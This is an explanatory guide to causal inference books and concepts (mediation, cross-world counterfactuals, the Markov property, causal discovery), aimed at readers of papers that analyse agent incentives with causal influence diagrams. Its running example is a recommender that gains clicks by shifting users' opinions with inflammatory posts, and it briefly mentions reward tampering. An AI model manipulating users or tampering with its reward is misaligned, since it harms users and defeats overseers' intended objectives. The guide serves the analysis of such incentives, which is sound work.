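The 0.2 is a natural indirect effect. Its definition comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001. With the neutral post as the starting point, the effects of switching to an inflammatory post are

total effect = E[U(1)] − E[U(0)] = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

natural direct effect = E[U(1, O(0))] − E[U(0)] = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

natural indirect effect = E[U(0, O(1))] − E[U(0)] = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

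where E stands for the average over users. The direct effect changes the post and leaves opinions as they were. The indirect effect keeps the neutral post but gives users the opinions they would have had after an inflammatory one.

The indirect effect here starts from the neutral post and adds the change in opinion, whereas the earlier comparison of 0.6 with 0.4 started from the inflammatory post and removed the change. Both give 0.2 because the post and the opinion contribute to clicks separately. Suppose instead that a shifted opinion raises the chance of a click by 0.2 on a neutral post and by 0.4 on an inflammatory one. Removing the change from the inflammatory post still lowers expected clicks by 0.2, but adding it to the neutral post raises them by only 0.1. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, call the first quantity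 the total natural indirect effect and the second the pure natural indirect effect. For incentives, the starting point is the decision an optimal agent makes, which is the inflammatory post in both versions of the example.

Pearl contrasts natural effects with controlled ones, which hold the intermediate variable at the same value for everyone. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, and for some patients the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If such a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, the natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient would have had no aspirin, and the drug does nothing on its own. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at one tablet is positive. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin with the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer needs the natural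 one to work out whether a version that caused no headaches would still work.

Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding opinion constant blocks the path through opinion and leaves the direct effect, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct arrow from post to click. Pearl therefore sends different values of D along different arrows, so that the function for opinion receives one post and the function for clicks receives another. The same method defines path-specific effects in larger graphs, where the analyst chooses which arrows carry the change. Pearl applies it to hiring, where an American court had asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This question concerns the direct effect of race, excluding any effect through qualifications.

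### The objection that no experiment can test them

U(1, O(0)) is a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines a post from one hypothetical world with an opinion from another. According to Pearl, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland argued in 1992 that measuring such a quantity requires testing the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without. Randomly assigning users to two groups does not help, because nobody can see what opinion a user in one group would have had in the other.

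The recommender example happens to avoid the problem. A neutral post shifts nobody's opinion, so U(1, O(0)) equals U(1, 0), the result of an ordinary intervention on both post and opinion. An experimenter who could set people's opinions could check the figure of 0.4.

Suppose that a fifth of users would hold the shifted opinion even after a neutral post. Experiments could still show that inflammatory posts get an average of 0.4 clicks per user when their opinions are unshifted and 0.8 when they are shifted. But the average of U(1, O(0)) also depends on which users make up that fifth. It is 0.6 if they click on inflammatory posts only when their opinions have shifted, and 0.4 if their opinions don't affect whether they click. No experiment that sets posts and opinions can distinguish these cases.

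Pearl's models settle the matter by assumption. If the noise in opinion is independent of the noise in clicks, then that fifth click like everyone else, and the average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. More generally, when the noise terms are independent and opinion is the only variable between post and click, Pearl shows that

natural indirect effect = Σ_o E(U | D=0, O=o) × [P(O=o | D=1) − P(O=o | D=0)]

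Everything on the right-hand side can come from data. The answer no longer depends on the SCM's exact functions, so choosing between one die and several does not change it, although that choice did change the answer for the individual user. But the formula assumes cross-world independence, which, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), randomisation cannot enforce and no data can falsify. Nabi and Benkeser describe a rival class of models, due to Robins, that makes assumptions only within a single world and so does not imply this independence. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an SCM does imply it, because it requires independent noise.

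Philip Dawid, whose 2002 hybrid of influence diagrams and causal models was a forerunner of the models in the incentive papers, goes further and objects to counterfactuals in general. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he distinguishes them from hypotheticals, which forecast what would happen if somebody took an action and which he accepts. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), he and Stephen Senn argue that potential responses are unnecessary for decisions. They say that treating these responses as real makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future, and that even then nobody has the information to use them.

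Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, share Dawid's wish for transparent and testable assumptions but, unlike Dawid, keep potential outcomes, using models that stay within one world. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that some systems have no realistic hidden variables that would make them deterministic, but argues that counterfactuals can still have probabilities. Beckers's rule is that if a model leaves out no causes, a variable's responses to different values of its parents must be independent. For the user who clicked on an inflammatory post, this rule would give a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.375, if only the post and the opinion influence clicks.

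### Questions that experiments can answer instead

Critics of cross-world quantities have proposed replacements such as the interventional effect. It is defined by assigning each user an opinion drawn at random from those that users have after a neutral post, instead of the user's own. In the example with a fifth of users, this gives 0.48 without any cross-world assumption. However, Nabi and Benkeser note that the effect concerns a change in the distribution of opinions, which may not describe how the treatment works, and that hardly anyone would carry out such an intervention.

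Another approach divides the treatment into parts. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser imagine that nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale. If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette does not affect blood pressure, then smokers of the new cigarettes will have the blood pressure of non-smokers but all the other effects of smoking. The cross-world quantity will be their rate of heart attacks, which researchers can measure. A platform could try something similar if it could separate the features of a post that attract clicks from those that change readers' opinions, but posts probably do not divide so neatly.

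Sometimes an experimenter can directly send different values along different arrows. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours, but colour might also affect speed, since other drivers may react differently to a red car. The auditors edit the footage so that a blue car appears red. The system then judges a car that looks red but moved as the blue car did, the combination that the natural direct effect requires.

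This works because the street and the system receive the colour separately. A user, by contrast, reads one post, which influences both their opinion and their click. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, even with ideal equipment, no experiment can sample a quantity that requires the same variable under two different conditions in the same case. Suppose posts also change a user's mood, and mood affects both opinion and clicks. U(1, O(0)) then requires the mood after a neutral post to compute the opinion, and the mood after an inflammatory post to compute the click. Raghavan and Bareinboim later prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026) that quantities beyond this limit cannot be calculated exactly from any experimental data unless the analyst makes assumptions about the functions.

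### When the functions are known

The functions of a designed system may be known. Beckers names computer programs, including AI systems, as a class that analysts can hope to model with no missing causes. Engineers can also restore a program to a saved state, change one input and run it again with the same random numbers. Robins and Greenland said the equivalent was impossible with patients. Noise can also be revealed later, as in the eye disease example. If a slow test for the rare condition exists, its result can contradict the claim that the blinded patient would have recovered without treatment.

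This reply is strong for the parts of the recommender that its engineers wrote. They can trace how a recorded click becomes reward and compute the reward that a different record would have produced. The same applies to many questions about reward tampering, where the path runs through code that computes the reward. However, nobody designed the users. An analyst can write down functions for their opinions and clicks, as in the example above, and calculate the 0.2 from them, but the result is true of real users only if the model describes them well. Experiments can check part of that description, such as the share of users whose opinions change, but the independence of the noise terms remains an assumption.

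## Pearl's Primer and the books read before and after it

The *Primer* teaches most of the causal notions described so far in 126 pages, excluding references and index. Pearl wrote it with Madelyn Glymour, a data analyst and science writer, and the biostatistician Nicholas Jewell. It grew out of a graduate course that Pearl had taught at UCLA for 20 years, but it is written for beginners. The blog of Pearl's group, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016), announced it as a book for undergraduates and new graduate students in statistics and other sciences that rely on data.

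In the preface to the Primer, Pearl and his co-authors complain that introductory statistics books warn against confusing association with causation but offer little besides randomised experiments. They wanted to fill that gap with a short book to use alongside a standard one, so they left out most of the theory of estimating effects precisely from limited data.

The mathematics in the *Primer* is mostly adding and multiplying probabilities. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain probability from the beginning in chapter 1, *Preliminaries*, and tell readers who already know the basics of probability, statistics and graph theory to skip to section 1.5. Chapter 2 covers what a causal graph implies about data, chapter 3 interventions, and chapter 4 counterfactuals.

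Most sections of the Primer end with study questions. In one from chapter 2, the reader uses a graph to find the smallest set of variables that would predict Y as accurately as all the other variables together. An incentive analyst uses much the same reasoning to work out which observations an agent could do without.

The authors' website has the preface, excerpts from each chapter and a list of corrections. The complete copies that circulate online carry a request not to distribute them without permission. *Sample of Solution Manual*, by Pearl, Li and colleagues, is free and answers one question per chapter, but only instructors can get the full manual. The numbering can confuse people studying alone, because question 1.2.1 is about the Monty Hall problem in the sample but not in the book. The website of DAGitty, a free program for drawing and analysing causal graphs, has interactive exercises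 to go with the book.

### Which parts to read

Papers on agent incentives use causal influence diagrams (CIDs), which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and utility. A reader who knows basic probability can prepare for these papers by reading about 50 pages of the *Primer*.

| Part | Pages | For CID papers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Simpson's paradox | 1–7 | Useful | Shows why data need a causal story |
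| 1.3.1–1.3.8 Probability, expected values | 7–17 | Needed, unless familiar | Agents maximise expected utility |
| 1.3.9–1.3.11 Variance, regression | 17–24 | Unnecessary | For fitting models to data |
| 1.4–1.5 Graphs, structural causal models | 24–32 | Needed | CIDs build on both |
| 2.1–2.4 Chains, forks, colliders, d-separation | 35–48 | Needed | Shows which observations can help an agent |
| 2.5 Testing and searching for graphs | 48–51 | Unnecessary | The analyst draws the graph |
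| 3.1 Interventions | 53–55 | Needed | Decisions act as interventions |
| 3.2–3.3 Adjustment, back-door criterion | 55–66 | Useful | For taking numbers from logs |
| 3.4 Front-door criterion | 66–70 | Unnecessary | For data with unrecorded common causes |
| 3.5 Conditional interventions | 70–72 | Needed | A policy has this form |
| 3.6 Inverse probability weighting | 72–75 | Unnecessary | An estimation method |
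| 3.7 Mediation | 75–78 | Needed | Prepares for nested counterfactuals |
| 3.8 Linear systems | 78–87 | Unnecessary | CID results don't assume linearity |
| 4.1–4.2 Defining and computing counterfactuals | 89–98 | Needed | The incentive definitions use them |
| 4.3 Probabilities and graphs of counterfactuals | 98–107 | Useful | For cases where the noise is unknown |
| 4.4.1–4.4.4 Applications | 107–114 | Mostly unnecessary | Only 4.4.2 is close to the papers |
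| 4.4.5 and 4.5.2 Mediation with counterfactuals | 114–116, 120–125 | Needed | Covers nested counterfactuals |
| 4.5.1 Attribution | 116–120 | Unnecessary | Concerns blame for past harm |

The Primer's opening example is worth reading even for those who skip the rest of chapter 1. It relabels the success rates from the kidney stone study as results for a drug, with sex in place of stone size, so the drug helps both men and women but appears to harm patients overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and as in the kidney stone study, the right comparison is within each group. The Primer then swaps the two treatment columns and splits the same numbers by blood pressure after treatment. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so this time the overall figures give the right answer.

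Section 4.4.2 of the Primer is useful because it describes a soft intervention, although the index has no entry for that term. In its example, doctors add 5 mg/l of insulin to whatever level each patient already has. This changes the rule that determines the level, but the level still depends on the patient's own circumstances. Averaging the results of experiments that set insulin to fixed levels can wrongly predict the effect of the added insulin, because patients who react strongly to insulin may have kept their own levels low.

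The section on attribution has little to do with incentives, but its example shows what counterfactuals add. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. Ignoring sampling error, the two data sets together imply that the drug caused the death of every user who chose it and died, even though it looks almost harmless in the first data set and beneficial in the second.

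### How far chapter 4 goes

Section 3.7 introduces direct effects with the example of a company that may discriminate by gender in hiring. Comparing equally qualified men and women gives a misleading estimate of the direct effect of gender on hiring if family income influences both qualifications and hiring, because qualifications are then a collider. The chapter's solution is to intervene on qualifications instead, which gives a controlled direct effect.

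Chapter 4 adds the natural effects. It introduces nested counterfactuals by name on page 116 and defines the total, controlled direct, natural direct and natural indirect effects on page 121. A reader who understands these pages can follow Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental control incentive.

The worked example in *Causal Inference in Statistics* is about a training programme that helps students pass an exam, partly by getting them to do more homework. With the programme, 75 per cent of students do more than three hours of homework a week, compared with 40 per cent without it.

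| | Pass rate with over three hours of homework | Pass rate with less |
|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 80% | 40% |
| Not in the programme | 30% | 20% |

The total effect on the pass rate is 0.46, the natural direct effect is 0.32 and the natural indirect effect is 0.035. The last two don't add up to the total because homework helps students more when they are also in the programme.

For incentives, the relevant number is the total effect minus the direct effect, or 0.14. Suppose an agent chooses whether to run the programme and wants students to pass. It will run the programme, and the students' chance of passing would fall by 0.14 if they then did only as much homework as they would have done without it. The natural indirect effect of 0.035 measures the effect of the change in homework when the programme is not run, which is the decision the agent rejects. Readers who remember only the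 formula labelled "indirect effect" could therefore badly underestimate how much an agent gains through a variable.

The chapter uses only simple graphs with one mediator between treatment and outcome. For indirect effects in general graphs, the notes cite a 2013 article by Ilya Shpitser. Twin networks get a single sentence and a reference to *Causality*.

### No decisions and no utilities

None of the book's graphs has a decision or utility node, and the index has no entry for decision nodes, utility nodes or influence diagrams. The reference list includes Howard and Matheson's "Influence diagrams", but the notes to chapter 1 cite it only as an early use of the factorisation rule.

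Section 3.5 of the Primer comes closest to describing an agent's policy. It covers rules that set X according to Z, including randomised ones. In one question, the reader works out the expected outcome if X is 1 whenever Z is above 2 and 0 otherwise. This involves evaluating a given rule, but an incentive analyst also has to find the best rule and then determine what it responds to.

A section on personal decisions stops at a similar point. In it, a cancer patient is deciding whether to have radiotherapy after surgery. In a trial, tumours came back in 14 per cent of patients who had both treatments and 39 per cent of those who had surgery alone. If radiotherapy never causes a recurrence, there is a 25 per cent chance that her tumour would come back without it but not with it. Whether that is worth the hardship depends on how she values each outcome. The book leaves this to her, but a utility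 node would represent those values.

### What readers and teachers make of it

The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes a review from *Mathematical Reviews* that describes the *Primer* as a simple and clear introduction that "clearly fills an important gap". Sellers choose which reviews to quote, but Neal also recommends the *Primer* as a first book.

One reader who had read *Causality* four or five times without learning to apply it thought the *Primer* was more likely to teach that skill. The same reader found its treatment of d-separation and the back-door and front-door criteria too short. The complaint is partly fair for d-separation. The section works through two graphs in detail, but their nodes are letters with no real-world meaning, so most people will need the exercises. The short treatment of the front-door criterion doesn't matter for CID papers.

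The complaint on LessWrong that the book is full of errors also has some basis. The errata file, last revised in July 2020, lists corrections sent to the publisher in 2016 and 2018. According to a footnote in chapter 4, one quantity in an example about education and salaries is, strictly speaking, undefined, because it conditions on a skill level that nobody in the example could have after the intervention. A copy with "Reprinted with revisions 2021" on the copyright page is the better one to buy.

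The University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics uses the book. Khamseh (2024), in *Methods for Causal Inference*, bases a lecture on chapter 4, which opens with a driver who avoids the freeway, spends an hour in traffic and regrets the choice. The hour is evidence about traffic that day, so it changes the driver's estimate of how long the freeway would have taken. Khamseh's version has friends who choose a busy bar and wish they had gone to another. Slides from the university for 2026 also follow chapter 4, including its step of applying a fully specified model to one individual.

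### The Book of Why

*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, presents the same ideas to the general public, mostly in words. Chapter 6 discusses Simpson's paradox. Pearl's *Data versus Science* (2020) describes chapter 8 as the story of how counterfactual logic made it possible to reason from populations to individuals. The book is good preparation for someone who doesn't yet see why data alone can't settle causal questions. It doesn't give readers the practice with d-separation or counterfactual calculations that they need to follow a CID paper. Readers who are comfortable with probability can start with the *Primer*.

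*The Book of Why* gives one side of a disputed history. In a 2018 exchange with Pearl, Kevin Gray, who had reviewed the book, doubted that it had solved problems that had defeated generations of statisticians, and pointed out that statisticians learn to watch for Simpson's paradox. Pearl replied that watching for the paradox is different from knowing which figures to trust when it appears. He cited a 2014 debate in *The American Statistician* in which, he said, no other participant offered a method for deciding. He also said he believed the book had already doubled the number of statisticians who could decide, but gave no count. The dispute is about who deserves credit and how much statisticians understood, neither of which affects incentive analysis.

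### Causality

*Causality* (2000; second edition 2009) is the full technical treatment. Chapter 1 introduces probability, graphs, d-separation and a first version of structural causal models. Chapter 3 covers how to calculate the effects of interventions from data, including the do-calculus, which the *Primer* mentions but does not teach. Only readers who want to check Carey and colleagues' proofs need most of chapter 3.

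CID papers cite Chapter 7 for its full definitions of structural causal models, interventions on them and potential responses. Everitt and colleagues need these to define a control incentive, which involves comparing an agent's utility across two hypothetical decisions in the same case.

Section 4.2 of the *Primer* gives the same definition of a counterfactual in simpler language, so chapter 7 is not essential for a first reading. Chapter 7 is more general and adds a set of axioms. According to the *Primer*'s notes, it also shows that Pearl's counterfactuals are logically equivalent to those of the philosopher David Lewis and to the potential outcomes that many statisticians use. Both books can confuse readers of the incentive papers because Pearl lets background variables depend on one another, whereas Everitt and colleagues give each node its own independent noise term.

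Pearl's 2009 survey *Causal Inference in Statistics: An Overview* is a shorter introduction to this material, free and about 50 pages long. It has the same main title as the *Primer* but is written for researchers.

### What If and the potential-outcomes tradition

Many courses pair Pearl with a book from the other main tradition. *References*, the reading list for a 2020 course at Macalester College, requires both the *Primer* and *Causal Inference: What If*, by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, which is free online. Authors in Hernán and Robins's tradition start from the outcomes each person would have under each treatment, and ask what assumptions allow researchers to estimate the average outcomes. Pearl starts from functions and derives the outcomes from them. The two approaches give the same answers, but Pearl's is closer to the work of an incentive analyst, who writes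 down a model of the agent's environment and calculates what would happen in it.

*What If* uses causal graphs, and it covers estimation and treatments that change over time in much more depth than the *Primer*. Its treatment strategies, under which a doctor adjusts the dose as the patient's condition changes, are policies for a series of decisions. An engineer who wants to use logs to learn how months of recommendations change users' opinions would get more help from *What If* than from any of Pearl's books.

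## Elements of Causal Inference, chapter by chapter

Peters and colleagues wrote *Elements of Causal Inference* for readers who know basic probability and some statistics or machine learning. It is longer and more demanding than the *Primer*, with about 210 pages before the appendices compared with 126. It uses definitions, theorems and proofs where the *Primer* works slowly through examples, and it includes short programs in the statistical language R that show how to simulate the models. The PDF is free from MIT Press. According to Peters and colleagues' web page for the book, it won the American Statistical Association's causality education award in 2018.

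The book gives chapters 3 to 5 to the problem of deciding which of two variables causes the other when no other variables are available. The authors acknowledge this bias in the preface. They had spent a decade on the problem, and they say it may be both "the most fundamental and the least realistic" part of the subject. Chapters 6 to 8 cover models with more variables, chapter 9 covers hidden variables, and chapter 10 covers time series. The authors also warn in the preface that learning a causal graph from data is "only doable in rather limited situations", and they don't promise that their algorithms will work on a reader's own problem.

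*Elements of Causal Inference* suggests starting at chapter 1, 3 or 6. Chapter 1 introduces causal models with examples from machine learning and genetics. One example is a data set that pairs images of handwritten digits with labels. Somebody may have told the writers which digits to draw, or the writers may have chosen the digits and recorded the labels themselves. Both procedures can produce the same data, but changing a label would change the image only in the first. Chapter 3 defines structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals for two variables, and chapter 6 defines them again for any number of variables. Anyone who has read the *Primer* can start at chapter 6.

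### Independent mechanisms

Chapter 2 discusses the principle of independent mechanisms, which gets less attention in the *Primer*. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. According to the principle, the mechanisms in a system do not influence one another, and knowing one provides no information about the others.

Peters and colleagues use the altitudes and average temperatures of cities as an example. We can write the joint distribution as P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude) or as P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature), and both are mathematically valid. But if we could raise the ground under a city, it would get colder, whereas heating the city would not change its altitude. Comparing countries gives a similar clue without any intervention. Austrians and Swiss may have built their cities at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between the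 two countries. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) can stay the same. In the other factorisation, we would expect both factors to differ.

The do-operator depends on this principle, because replacing one factor and keeping the rest makes sense only if one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. The principle also supports the assumption that noise terms are independent. The value of a noise term selects the function that applies at its node, so dependence between two noise terms would make one mechanism informative about another.

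The principle of independent mechanisms can fail when design or evolution has tuned the mechanisms to each other, as happens with trained agents. For example, training fits a recommender's policy to the way users respond to posts, so if users lose interest in politics and engineers retrain the system, the policy changes too. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the decision no function until the agent selects a policy. Their models therefore assume independent mechanisms in the agent's environment, but not in how the agent chooses its policy.

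### The Markov property and faithfulness

Section 6.5 covers the two assumptions that connect a graph with data. A distribution has the Markov property with respect to a graph if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For distributions with a density, this is equivalent to the density factorising into one factor per node, and to d-separated variables being independent. Many textbooks assume the Markov property at the start, but Peters and colleagues prove that it holds for the distribution of any structural causal model with independent noise.

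The section also gives a general answer to the *Primer*'s exercise about the smallest set of variables for predicting Y. That set is Y's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. An agent can rarely observe the whole Markov blanket of its utility, because some of it depends on a decision the agent hasn't yet made.

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov property, and it fails when effects cancel. Suppose X is the number of inflammatory posts a user sees, Y is how agitated the user becomes, and Z is the number of clicks, with each variable measured as a difference from its average:

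X = N_X

Y = 2X + N_Y

Z = 3Y − 6X + N_Z

Each post adds two points of agitation, and each point adds three clicks. But each post also costs six clicks directly, because users find it unpleasant. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

Z = 3(2X + N_Y) − 6X + N_Z = 3N_Y + N_Z

The posts term has dropped out, so posts and clicks are independent even though the graph has two open paths between them. The same data also fit the graph posts → agitation ← clicks, in which agitation has no effect on clicks. An analyst who trusted that graph would conclude that no system could gain clicks by agitating users. But in the true model, a system that agitated them by means other than inflammatory posts would gain three clicks for every point of agitation.

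Exact cancellation is unlikely if the coefficients are arbitrary numbers, but Peters and colleagues point out that coefficients such as 1 and −1 are common. Spending a sum of money, for example, reduces what is left by exactly that sum. Engineers who write reward functions also like round numbers, so cancellations may be less rare in designed systems than people usually argue.

The book also defines a weaker condition, causal minimality, which requires only that removing any arrow would break the Markov property. The example satisfies it. Posts and clicks are independent overall, but they are dependent among users who are equally agitated, so removing the arrow from posts to clicks would break the Markov property.

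Using d-separation to show that an observation is worthless to an agent requires only the Markov property. Faithfulness matters to people inferring the graph from data, including some researchers who study what agents have learned about the world.

### Learning a graph from data

Learning a causal graph from data is called causal discovery or structure learning. Chapter 4 begins by showing that for any joint distribution of two real-valued variables X and Y, there is a structural causal model with an arrow from X to Y that produces it, and another with an arrow from Y to X. An analyst therefore has to restrict the functions or the noise to find the direction.

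One such restriction is that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. Except in special cases, data that fit this description in one direction don't fit it in the other. In one of the book's exercises, X is equally likely to be any number between 1 and 3, and Y = 2X + N, where N is equally likely to be any number between −0.5 and 0.5. Whatever X is, Y falls within half a unit of 2X. But if Y is 4, X can be anything from 1.75 to 2.25, and if Y is 1.6, X must be between 1 and 1.05. The spread of X depends on Y, so no model in which Y causes X with independent added noise fits the data. The main exception is a straight-line relationship in which both the cause and the noise are normally distributed, because such data fit equally well in both directions.

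With real data, a program fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the errors are independent of the input. On altitudes and temperatures from German weather stations, a model with additive noise fits reasonably well only in the direction from altitude to temperature. Peters and colleagues claim only that studies of the method found success rates above chance. An analyst who is unsure whether posts change opinions should not rely on this method when an experiment is possible.

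Chapter 7 extends discovery to more variables, where conditional independence provides further clues. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, assumes faithfulness and works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or given some set of other variables.
3. Find each pair of unconnected variables that are both connected to a third. If the third was not in the set that made the pair independent, point both arrows at it.
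4. Add any other arrows needed to avoid cycles or further colliders.

In the example of the two coins and the bell that rings if either lands heads, the coins are independent without conditioning on anything, so the algorithm removes the line between them and points both remaining lines at the bell. For clouds, rain and wet pavement, it removes the line between clouds and pavement because they are independent given rain. It cannot orient the remaining lines, since a chain in either direction and a fork from rain all imply the same independence. In the example where effects cancelled, the algorithm would return the wrong graph, with clicks causing agitation.

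Other methods score each possible graph by how well it fits the data and search for the best. The search is hard because the number of graphs grows so quickly, from 25 for three variables to 543 for four and more than four billion billion for ten. With limited data, the results of independence tests can also conflict, so that no graph is consistent with all of them.

Data from several settings can help identify a variable's causes, because the mechanism that produces the variable should stay the same when other parts of the system change. Peters and colleagues simulate two settings in which X₁ and X₂ cause Y, and Y causes X₃. In an ordinary regression on all 1,100 observations, all three variables are highly significant predictors of Y. Invariant causal prediction searches for sets of variables that predict Y in the same way in both settings, and it correctly returns only X₁ and X₂.

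For an incentive analyst, the most useful part of the chapter may be the half-page on known causal orderings. If we know the order of the variables, finding the graph reduces to deciding which earlier variables each later one depends on, a standard statistical problem. Engineers often know the order. For example, a recommender's logs record when it showed a post and when the user clicked. Engineers still have to consider common causes missing from the logs.

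### What section 8.2 does with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards. In the episodic version, the environment resets after a limited number of actions, as when a dealer reshuffles the cards. Section 8.2 draws this version as a causal graph with a node for each state and action, one for the return and one for a hidden variable that may influence the whole system. The agent controls only the rule that determines each action from the current state, so changing its strategy is an intervention on the action nodes.

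The section uses the graph to estimate how well a new strategy would perform from records made under an old one. The method, inverse probability weighting, gives each recorded episode the weight

(probability of its actions under the new strategy) / (probability of its actions under the old strategy)

and averages the weighted returns. It can be applied to the earlier platform that showed inflammatory posts to 80 per cent of users interested in politics and 20 per cent of the others. Suppose it wants to know the click rate if it showed them to 20 per cent of both groups. Interested users who saw an inflammatory post get the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and interested users who saw a calm one get 0.8/0.2 = 4. Everyone else keeps a weight of 1. The estimate is

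0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.47

which matches the earlier calculation from the full model. This time we needed no model of how users decide to click, only the logs and the two rules for choosing posts. The old strategy must have tried every action that the new one might take, and a few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable.

Two applications show how knowledge of the graph helps. In blackjack, the suits of the cards don't affect who wins, so a player learning the game can ignore them and has far fewer situations to learn about. In the second, a search engine sets a numerical threshold that determines how many advertisements appear above its results. Users see the advertisements but not the threshold, so the engine can base its weights on the number of advertisements, which takes only a few values, and get a more precise estimate from the same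 data.

The blackjack result is the closest the section comes to incentive analysis. Peters and colleagues prove that, under conditions that blackjack meets, at least one optimal strategy ignores the suits. Everitt and colleagues ask a similar question about a single decision. They define a response incentive, which exists on a variable only if every optimal policy responds to that variable.

Otherwise, the section is about how much reward a strategy earns, whereas an incentive analyst wants to know how the strategy earns it. In the earlier example of a platform that chose posts by coin toss, weighting the logs would correctly estimate the gain from inflammatory posts, but would not reveal that most of it comes from changing what users care about. The section also takes the reward as given and doesn't consider an agent that interferes with how its reward is computed. Its authors describe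 the section as a small first step towards linking causality and reinforcement learning.

An exercise in chapter 6 resembles an agent's problem more closely, although it doesn't mention agents. It has the functions X = N_X, Y = (X − 4)² + N_Y and Z = X² + Y² + N_Z, where each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The reader may fix either X or Y and must minimise the expected value of Z. Setting Y to 0 gives an expected value of 1, while the best value of X, about 2.87, gives about 10.9. An agent that wanted a low Z would therefore much rather control Y than X.

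### Notation and nested counterfactuals

The notation in *Elements* differs from that in the CID papers. In the table, C is a structural causal model.

| | Peters and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise term for Y | N_Y | ε^Y |
| Distribution of Y after setting X to x | P_Y^(C; do(X:=x)) | Pr(Y_x) |
| Distribution of Y after giving X a new rule g | P_Y^(C; do(X:=g(…))) | Pr(Y_g) |
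| Y in a particular case, had X been x | P_Y^(C∣Z=z; do(X:=x)), where z is the evidence about the case | Y_x(ε), where ε is the noise in that case |
| Y, had Z taken the value it would have under X=x | No notation | Y_(Z_x) |
| Policy | π(a∣s), the probability of action a in state s | π, a function from observations and noise to a decision |

Peters and colleagues write counterfactuals with the evidence and then the intervention in the superscript, which is the order in which they are used. Everitt and colleagues follow Pearl and attach the intervention to the variable, which lets them nest one counterfactual inside another, as in U_{O_d}.

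*Elements* does not teach nested counterfactuals. Its sections on counterfactuals don't define the nested kind, and its index has no entry for nested counterfactuals, mediation, influence diagrams or utility. The closest it comes is an example about drug trials, in which taking any pill affects recovery through the patient's psychology and the drug also has a biochemical effect. Comparing the drug with a placebo, rather than with no treatment, separates the biochemical effect from the psychological one, provided that both pills have the same psychological effect.

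Section 6.9 represents each patient by fixed values of the noise terms, so a reader could work out how to build a nested counterfactual by running the model twice with the same noise, but reading pages 120 to 125 of the *Primer* is easier.

### A route through the book

A reader preparing for CID papers needs about 50 pages of *Elements*:

- **Sections 1.3 and 1.4 (pages 5–13)** explain what a causal model adds to a statistical one. Readers of the *Primer* can skip them.
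- **Section 2.1 (pages 16–21)** covers independent mechanisms.
- **Sections 3.1 to 3.4 (pages 33–39)** introduce interventions and counterfactuals with two variables, and show why experiments can't always settle a counterfactual.
- **Sections 6.1 to 6.5 (pages 81–109)** are the core, covering graphs, structural causal models, interventions, counterfactuals, the Markov property and faithfulness.

Section 6.3 is especially useful because it covers soft interventions as well as do(X=x). It also proves that X can affect Y only if a directed path leads from X to Y, and that such a path does not guarantee an effect. Graphical tests for incentives have the same limitation.

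Sections 6.6 and 6.7, on adjustment and the do-calculus, can wait until the reader has data to analyse. Section 8.2 is worth reading for anyone who works with logs from a deployed agent. Chapters 4 and 7 are for people who don't know the graph and want to learn it from data. Chapter 5 and the rest of chapter 8 apply causal ideas to prediction, for example to explain why extra unlabelled data helps with some tasks but not others. Most readers of CID papers can skip these, along with the physics in section 2.3, the material on algorithmic information in sections 4.1.9, 6.10 and 6.11, and chapters 9 and 10.

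Someone who wants only one book should choose the *Primer*, because it covers nested counterfactuals and is easier. *Elements* is the better second book for people from machine learning, who may find its definitions clearer than the *Primer*'s informal explanations, and for anyone who expects to read research that relies on faithfulness or causal discovery.

Chapters 3 to 9 each end with problems, some of which involve simulating data. Peters and colleagues' web page also lists known mistakes in the book and has Jupyter notebooks by Peters and Niklas Pfister, which combine explanations with code that readers can run and change. The notebooks include coding exercises and are self-contained, so a reader can try them without having finished the book.

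## Adding decisions and utilities to a causal graph

Influence diagrams add nodes for an agent's choices and goals to a directed acyclic graph. Neither the *Primer* nor *Elements* has such nodes. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how people can make better decisions, and many computer science textbooks call them decision networks.

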